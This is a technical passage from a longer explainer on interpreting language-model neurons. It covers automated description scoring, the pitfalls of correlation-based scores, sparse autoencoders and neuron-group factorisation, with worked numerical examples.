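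2. **Simulation.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and some passages, without the activations. For each token, it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
3. **Scoring.** A program computes the correlation between the simulated and real activations over all the tokens in all the passages.

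This simulation score is the same correlation that researchers use to compare two neurons, with the simulated activations $\hat a$ in place of the second neuron's:

$$r = \frac{E[(a-\mu_a)(\hat a-\mu_{\hat a})]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description mentions only the word "stop". The table shows made-up activations on two short passages.

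| Token | Please | don't | stop | singing | The | bus | stop | moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The score is 0.64. Halving all the simulated values wouldn't change it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The false alarm on "bus stop" causes nearly all of the shortfall from 1. If the second passage had been "The bus was late", the simulated values there would all have been zero and the score would have been 0.99. The same description can therefore get a mediocre or nearly perfect score, depending on whether the passages include text on which it fails.

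OpenAI also defined an ablation score, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones while the model runs:

$$1-\frac{E\big[D(\text{simulated},\ \text{real})\big]}{E\big[D(\text{average},\ \text{real})\big]}$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The numerator measures how much the model's next-token predictions with simulated activations differ from those with real ones. The denominator measures the same difference when the neuron's average activation is used in place of the simulated ones. A score of 1 means the simulation preserves the model's predictions, and 0 means it does no better than the average.

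Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that OpenAI considered this the better measure but mostly used correlation, which took much less compute and was a reasonable proxy. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, because a description could score well by using wording that the describing and simulating models could interpret but a human reader could not.

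### Scores across GPT-2 XL

OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Pichat and colleagues report that the average score was only 0.15. Scores were lower in deeper layers. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons uninteresting. The method worked less well on larger models.

A description may score low because it is wrong, because the simulation is poor even with a good description, or because the neuron has no short description. Descriptions written by people also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's, so poor writing by GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4's descriptions did tend to be too broad, which better writing could fix.

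To see whether other directions in activation space were easier to describe than neurons, OpenAI started from random directions in layer 10. GPT-4 described each direction and simulated its activations, and the researchers then adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, repeating the cycle several times. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, the procedure optimised only the directions for this score, and finding directions that are easy to describe does not show that the model uses them.

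These scores also depend on the choice of passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions. "Random-only" scoring uses five random passages, and "top-and-random" scoring uses five top passages and five random ones. Random passages represent ordinary text, but a neuron that fires rarely may not fire in any of them, which makes the correlation very noisy. Including top passages solves this problem and produces higher scores, but the neuron then fires far more often than it does in ordinary text. The averages for layer 10 are top-and-random scores.

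*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how high a top-and-random score can be without any description. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 everywhere else averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. The comparison unfairly favors the rule, because GPT-4 wasn't told which passages were the top ones. But it shows that a description could score about 0.2 just by identifying the right kind of passage, without indicating which tokens in it activate the neuron.

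However, the descriptions contain information about their neurons. Chen repeated the simulations with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. The average score was 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons.

### Testing the descriptions with the highest scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a high score means a description is accurate. They counted roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random.

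To look for false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put each into a sentence and checked whether the neuron activated. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron whose description was four-digit years activated on "1959" but not "2003". Another, whose description was days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday".

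The low recall may be partly due to the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations, which may not show what causes the weak ones. A higher threshold might therefore have raised recall. It would not have removed the false positives, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on "2003" also stays below any higher threshold.

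Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, since OpenAI's scores for these neurons were all between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, within that range, a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a more accurate description.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the error can only lower the score if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the probability of this is $1-0.999^5$, or 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always score perfectly, even though half of what it lists doesn't activate the neuron.

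The descriptions are also often vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope open. A neuron described as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items" might respond to all Italian food or only to pizza toppings. It is also unclear whether a description such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

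Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's output. In one of their examples, the model receives the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

They ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the activations of many neurons at once. They chose the neurons by the scores of descriptions that mention the concept, by how well their activations correlate with the concept's tokens, or at random. Choosing by description scores did about as well as choosing at random on most tasks and somewhat better on numbers. Choosing by correlation did far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.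 The activation statistics therefore contained useful information about which neurons matter, but the written descriptions lost most of it.

### When a neuron rarely fires

Even a description with few errors can mostly fit passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 0.1% of passages, and its description fits 95% of those passages (a sensitivity, or recall, of 95%) and 5% of the others (a specificity of 95%). The neuron then fires strongly on only about 2% of the passages that the description fits.

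Out of 100,000 passages, the neuron fires on 100, and the description flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or 1.9%, activate the neuron. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of passages on which the neuron fires,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The next table applies this to the same description at different firing rates. It also shows the correlation between firing and being flagged, with each coded as 1 or 0.

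| Passages on which the neuron fires | Flagged passages that activate it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.13 |

A test with equal numbers of top and random passages resembles the first row, while ordinary text resembles the last. This difference helps explain why top-and-random scores are higher than random-only scores. If a neuron activates as rarely as in the last row, specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half of the flagged passages to activate it.

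The description is still useful for finding examples, because a flagged passage is about 19 times as likely as an average passage to activate the neuron. But the description is not enough to conclude that the neuron is active in a particular passage.

### Cheaper scores and sanity checks

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulating model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five scores that take less compute. They were mainly for the features of sparse autoencoders, but they also work for neurons. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a passage, then says whether the passage contains something that fits the description. Fuzzing scoring also marks some of the passage's tokens, and the model says whether the marked tokens fit.

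Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones. The description in the last table has a balanced accuracy of 95% in every row. Balanced accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare descriptions across neurons with different firing rates, but it does not measure what share of the passages flagged in ordinary text would be false alarms.

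The way a program builds the test can also reveal the answers. Chen examined fuzzing tests for sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia, a website that displays features and their descriptions. The program marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the non-activating passages have, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

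The language models did not necessarily exploit the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of the one original scoring model Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures that researchers have used or could use to score descriptions. In one example, a neuron that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog picture activates it. Only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union (IoU).

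A reliable measure of how well a description fits a neuron should pass two sanity checks. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels where the concept is absent, which imitates a description that is too broad. The measure should give a lower score in both cases.

We can apply both tests to a made-up neuron whose activation is 1 on ten of 10,000 passages and 0 on the rest. The narrow description fits five of the ten, and the broad one fits all ten plus ten other passages. AUC is the probability that a random passage that fits the description has a higher activation than a random passage that doesn't, with ties counting as half.

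| Measure | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The five missed firings hardly change the difference of means for the narrow description because they are averaged with almost 10,000 silent passages. The ten false alarms hardly change balanced accuracy for the broad description because they are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 silent passages.

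Oikarinen and colleagues ran their tests on neurons and linear probes in vision and language models. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision). They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

Correlation passed only when computed over the whole dataset. Top-and-random sampling failed because five random passages rarely include text that a broad description wrongly covers, as in the example of "2000" and "2001".

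Scoring on the full distribution therefore gives a more accurate result but needs many more judgements. *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost of human ratings for vision networks about 40-fold. It samples the most informative inputs more often, uses weights to correct for this, and statistically combines several noisy ratings of each input.

### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

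In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce tried to improve the descriptions themselves. They described both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using passages from chatbot conversations and web pages.

Describing a neuron's positive and negative activations separately can reveal how the two are related. For example, one neuron activates most positively on words such as "Eastern" and "east coast", and most negatively on places in the US Pacific Northwest.

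Choi and colleagues got higher scores by putting brackets around the strongly activated tokens instead of listing an activation beside each token. They also had the explaining model write many candidate descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron, the candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. If the model had written only one description, it could easily have been a vague one, and a researcher might then have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

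GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring description directly. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each pole of every neuron in Llama. To rank so many candidates cheaply, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

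One of the researchers also described 100 neurons by hand. On new passages, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The researcher was at a disadvantage because the model wrote 25 descriptions per neuron while the researcher wrote only about three, and because the simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary, larger Llama model as the simulator, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.34.

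Replacing the simulator changed the scores far more than replacing the human with a machine did. The average of 0.61 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15, because the simulator, the model under study and the passages all differ. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top passages and five random ones, so top passages made up 80% of their test and half of OpenAI's. They acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover lower activations. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text, and concluded that applications such as steering need a score that measures precision.

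### Describing several patterns in one neuron

A single description may have to be vague to cover everything that activates a neuron. Two methods allow several parts instead. *NeuronScope* lets GPT-4o write broad first descriptions from the top passages and then split them into separate conditions. A program groups conditions with similar meanings, and GPT-4o rewrites the representative of each group in up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, and a simulator selects the one with the highest score. (Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire also used AI agents to write descriptions.)

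*NeuronScope* covers 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the ranges across the layers.

| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Patterns per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Rewriting improved the average score in every layer, which is expected because the procedure selects for the score. But both columns come from descriptions that have already been split, so the table doesn't show whether splitting helps. The study compares its method with Transluce's only through example descriptions, without scores. It also chose the neurons that fire most often in each layer, and these may not be typical.

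The number of patterns listed for a neuron is an unreliable measure of how polysemantic it is. Transluce's method gave one Llama neuron a single description, about towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often mentioned with a university. *NeuronScope* listed three patterns for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and the name of any town. The third pattern includes the other two, so they look more like one meaning described at three levels of generality than three separate meanings.

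The second method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, gives each concept a weight. One neuron's description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method predicts the neuron's activation on an image by multiplying each weight by the probability that the concept is present and adding up the products. The weights let a description include concepts that activate the neuron only moderately, which a plain phrase can't express.

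The method first identifies which concepts are present in each image, either from labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then fits a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and adds the most useful concepts one by one, up to ten.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions on random images. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, activations simulated from descriptions made with SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. In one of the larger vision transformers, the averages were 0.22 and 0.05. The simulator was another version of SigLIP, so it may have shared some mistakes with the version used to make the descriptions, but the new method kept its advantage when the simulator came from a different family of models.

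The ablation scores were much lower, at 0.07 for the new method and 0.02 for the best earlier one. So even a description that predicts a neuron's activations moderately well replaces very little of what the neuron contributes to the model's output.

Oikarinen and Weng also covered the whole range of activations because most of a neuron's effect came from images outside its top activations. They removed each ResNet-50 neuron in turn and measured the change on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a language model have most of their effect near the extremes of activation, so top texts may be more representative in language models than top images are in vision models.

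### Describing what a neuron does to the output

All these descriptions cover what activates a neuron, but not what it adds to the stream. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two methods to describe neurons by their outputs. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the output vector and gives GPT-4o-mini the tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange sets the neuron's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take less compute than searching a large corpus for the texts that activate the neuron most.

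The researchers tested each description against both the neuron's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would succeed half the time in the first test and a third of the time in the second.

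The next table shows the input test on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of the description | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Transluce's selected descriptions | 89.8% |
| Top texts, one attempt | 85.6% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |

The two output-based methods do worse, but they still do clearly better than guessing, without having seen any text that activates the neuron. The words that a neuron promotes are therefore often related to the text that activates it. But the test is lenient. A description passes even if its five sentences activate the neuron only slightly more than the neutral ones, so a high pass rate is compatible with the many false positives that Huang and colleagues found.

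The ranking was reversed in the output test. For features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions based on top texts passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those based on VocabProj and 54.9% for those based on TokenChange. Combining top texts with both kinds of output information worked better than using any one source, except that Transluce's descriptions remained slightly ahead on the input test.

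Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of why the combination helps. One feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also used output-based descriptions to find text that activates some seemingly dead sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2.

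## Splitting activations into sums of simpler parts

A neuron that responds to several things is hard to describe in one phrase, so many researchers break activations into simpler parts and describe those instead. They use the term "linear decomposition" for two different operations. An exact decomposition splits a neuron's input, which is a weighted sum, into terms that add up to exactly that input. In a learned decomposition, researchers fit a set of directions to a dataset and write a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few of them, plus an error. The terms of an exact decomposition may not mean anything to a reader. Learned directions are usually easier to interpret, but they leave out part of what the layer computes.

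### Dividing a neuron's input exactly

The residual stream is a running sum, so a neuron's weighted sum of its entries has one term for the token's original vector $h_0$ and one for each earlier layer's addition:

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = w_{\text{in}} \cdot h_0 + \sum_\ell w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{Attn}_\ell + \sum_\ell w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Take the made-up gated neuron from the first section, with $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0, -1)$, on the token with stream vector $(2, 1, -1)$. Suppose the token's original vector was $(1, 1, 0)$, an attention layer added $(0.5, 0, -1)$ and an earlier MLP layer added $(0.5, 0, 0)$. The dot products of these three vectors with $w_{\text{in}}$ are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's up sum of 3, so half of the sum comes from the attention layer.

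The MLP term can be split further by neuron. An earlier neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$ contributes $a_i\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out},i})$. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, this gives 300,800 terms, one for each neuron in the 47 earlier layers.

Normalisation makes the terms harder to interpret. Many models divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries before the MLP layer uses it. In the example the divisor is 1.41, so the terms become 0.71, 1.06 and 0.35, which add up to the new total of 2.12. But if we delete what the attention layer added, the divisor changes to 1.04, and the total falls by 0.68 rather than by the attention layer's term of 1.06. Each term is a component's share of the sum on this token, which can differ from the effect of removing that component.

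The split also applies only up to the activation function. If one component contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the output is 1, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. In a gated neuron, the gate and up sums each split exactly into components, but their product has a term for every pair of components.

### Sorting a neuron's texts by what it read

We can instead split the same sum into one term for each entry of the stream. In the example, the products of weights and entries are $(2, 0, 1)$, which again add up to 3. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) calls this list of products a neuron embedding and uses it to sort the texts that activate a neuron. Two texts have similar lists if they activate the neuron through the same entries, whatever their wording.

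Foote ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, Foote kept up to 100 texts on which the activation reached at least 75% of the neuron's known maximum. Taking the first 100 to qualify instead of the 100 highest made the set more varied. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the most similar groups until all remaining groups were at least 0.5 apart, measured as one minus cosine similarity.

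One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of them about numbers of events. Another neuron had a common pattern and a rare one, with almost 50 texts showing the common pattern for every text showing the rare one. A reader who saw 20 of these texts at random would miss the rare pattern about two-thirds of the time.

Clustering the plain stream vectors gave looser groups than clustering neuron embeddings, which are the stream vectors multiplied by the neuron's weights. The median distance within clusters was 0.31 with plain stream vectors and 0.21 with neuron embeddings. The distance between clusters was 0.63 with plain stream vectors and 0.73 with neuron embeddings. These distances don't establish that the clusters match distinct meanings, which Foote judged only from examples.

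Another weakness is that the distances between neuron embeddings depend partly on the stream's axes, which are arbitrary. Suppose a neuron has weights $(1, 1)$ and two texts have stream vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The neuron embeddings are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0, so the texts look unrelated. If we rotate all three vectors 45 degrees clockwise, the weights become $(1.41, 0)$ and the texts $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The neuron's input is still 1 on both texts, but both embeddings are now $(1, 0)$, with a cosine of 1. The effect is probably less extreme for real neurons, which spread their weights over hundreds of entries.

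### How a sparse autoencoder works

A learned decomposition starts from the activations of a whole layer. If superposition is common, a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and no amount of sorting one neuron's texts will reveal the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such combinations. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which takes an activation vector $a$ and tries to reproduce it:

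$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder $W_e$ computes how active each feature is, and these activations form the vector $f$. The decoder $W_d$ has one column for each feature, which is the feature's direction in activation space. The constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ shift the values. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

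over a large set of activation vectors. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, rewards low feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. The decoder's columns must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty is necessary because an SAE usually has more features than there are neurons, so many different sums give the same vector. The earlier example of superposition had three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The activation vector $(-1, 1.73)$ equals $2d_2$. But the three directions add up to zero, so the vector also equals $d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3$, or $5d_1 + 7d_2 + 5d_3$. The penalty selects the first of these sums because its coefficients are smallest.

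Suppose the encoder uses these same directions and the constants are zero. On $(-1, 1.73)$, the dot products are −1, 2 and −1, ReLU turns them into 0, 2 and 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE activates the right two features at half strength and reconstructs only half of the vector. The penalty also makes features too weak, though by less, even when only one concept is present. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on $(-1, 1.73)$ is lowest when $f_2$ is 1.95 instead of 2.

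### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied this method to a one-block transformer whose MLP layer had 512 ReLU neurons. They chose such a small model partly because a feature's effect on the predicted tokens is almost linear when no further layers follow. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mainly analysed one with 4,096. During training, they repeatedly looked for features that had stopped activating, and reset them to fit examples that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million.

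One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Fixing the feature at a high value made the model produce text that matched this interpretation. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. The neuron whose activations correlated most with the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons had a substantial coefficient in the feature's direction.

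To find out whether typical features are this clear, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples came from evenly spaced intervals across the activation range, which avoids judging a neuron only by its top texts. The rater formed a hypothesis, then gave up to 14 points in total for confidence in it, how well the examples and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The table shows the result with two other comparisons from the same study.

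| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a language model in recognising promoted tokens from a description (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model, trained from a different random start | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A median of 0 means that for a typical neuron, the rater could not form any hypothesis. The difference is far too large for the choice of examples to explain, but it comes from one rater, who was also one of the researchers, and from a model with only 512 neurons. Larger models have far more neurons, and some of those might be easier to interpret. The rating was also based on a single hypothesis per neuron, so a neuron with three clear patterns could score badly even if a reader could describe each pattern. Readable features alone are not evidence of what a model has learned, because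 SAEs find some even in networks with random weights.

Most of the learned features did not correspond to single neurons. In a comment published with the study, Neel Nanda described an SAE he trained on a similar one-layer model. About 4% of the SAE's features were well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many.

Deeper models were harder to decompose at first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports "mixed success" on MLP layers. Many features were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others never activated, so a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer than half of its features in regular use. Many later SAEs work on the residual stream instead, where their features have no direct connection to individual neurons.

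### Groups of neurons that activate together

Matrix factorisation keeps this connection. The researcher puts the layer's activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as a product:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons that tend to activate together, and $Y$ gives the strength of every group on every token. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) explains that several standard methods differ only in the restrictions they put on the product of $Z$ and $Y$. Principal component analysis requires the columns of $Z$ to be perpendicular, and k-means clustering allows only one column per token. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it can't handle the negative activations of gated neurons. The semi-nonnegative version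 requires only the strengths in $Y$ to be non-negative.

The table shows an invented example with two groups, $(2, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$.

| Token | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Neuron 2 belongs to both groups. On token 3 the groups' contributions to it cancel, so anyone who studied only this neuron would think nothing relevant was happening there.

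In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-nonnegative factorisation to MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 groups. Their program starts from random matrices and improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn. It keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$, so every group has few neurons. Multiplying a group by the neurons' output vectors gives the direction the group adds to the residual stream.

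GPT-4o-mini described each group from the texts with the highest strengths in $Y$. More than 75% of the groups matched new sentences that fitted their description better than they matched neutral sentences. The groups did about as well on this test as publicly available SAEs, and better than an SAE with the same number of features trained on the same data. In a steering test, the researchers amplified each group while the model continued "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The groups did better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often did at least as well as a difference of means computed from labelled sentences.

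The comparison is less favourable to factorisation than it looks. An SAE with only 100 features is a weak baseline, since SAEs normally have more features than the layer has neurons. The researchers drew 100 features at random from the public SAEs, and these may include many narrow ones that are hard to steer with. A factorisation with fewer than 500 groups can represent only broad, common patterns. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale systematic comparisons are still scarce.

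The groups do show how concepts can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues found that the groups for all seven days of the week share a core of neurons. Amplifying this core raised every day's score by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in one day's group raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. A core neuron would seem to simply mean "day of the week", while the neurons specific to Tuesday make sense only in combination with the core.

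### Splitting a neuron's weights without activation data

All the learned methods so far depend on a corpus, which may not contain rare patterns. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, avoid this problem by splitting the weights instead. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that affect only a small set of related tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels.

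The method relies on kurtosis, which is high for a direction that strongly affects only a few tokens. If a direction raises the scores of 1% of the vocabulary by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, these changes have a kurtosis of 98. If it raises two unrelated sets of that size, the kurtosis is only 48. Maximising kurtosis therefore tends to separate the sets. Avrahamy and colleagues found support for this in real models by examining neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

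For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix, arranged so that $vU$ lists the scores of all the tokens. The first part rewards high kurtosis and the rest keeps $v$ close to $w$, since otherwise the search could settle on some sharp direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. After finding a channel, the program hides the tokens most affected by it and searches again, 50 times in all. Together, the channels reproduce the direction of the original weight vector with a cosine above 0.95.

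Finding the channels requires no text, but describing and testing them does. The researchers used 2 million tokens to find examples for each channel, and a language model wrote the descriptions. They then generated 40 sentences that fitted each description and 40 that did not. For 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the layer, the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. The same test gave 33% to 49% for the SAE features closest to the neuron's weights and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The SAEs were trained to decompose the residual stream, not single neurons, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they do their usual task.

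Removing a channel from the weights nearly silenced the neuron on texts assigned to that channel and barely affected it on others. The first result follows partly from the design, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product with the stream, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that same dot product. The small effect on other texts is more informative, because it means the channels overlap little.

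Descriptions assembled from the channels also did well against Transluce's, which come from top-activating texts. For 150 Llama neurons, a language model judged which description better explained a given activation. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it preferred the channel-based description in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the highest activations, channels were nearly tied with another method, which combines top texts with the tokens that the neuron's input weights favour. This fits the earlier evidence that top texts reveal little about a neuron's lower activations. The channel method should work best in layers whose weights line up with the vocabulary, which Avrahamy and colleagues think is most true of middle layers. In the test with generated sentences, it beat SAE features by 71% to 49% in layer 18 of Llama, but by only 10 to 12 percentage points in the other three layers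 tested, so the evidence that it works best in middle layers is thin.

### What a learned dictionary leaves out

A neuron's activation is a quantity that the model really computes, whereas an SAE's output is an approximation. Researchers usually measure its quality by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{E\big[\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2\big]}{E\big[\lVert a - E[a]\rVert^2\big]}$$

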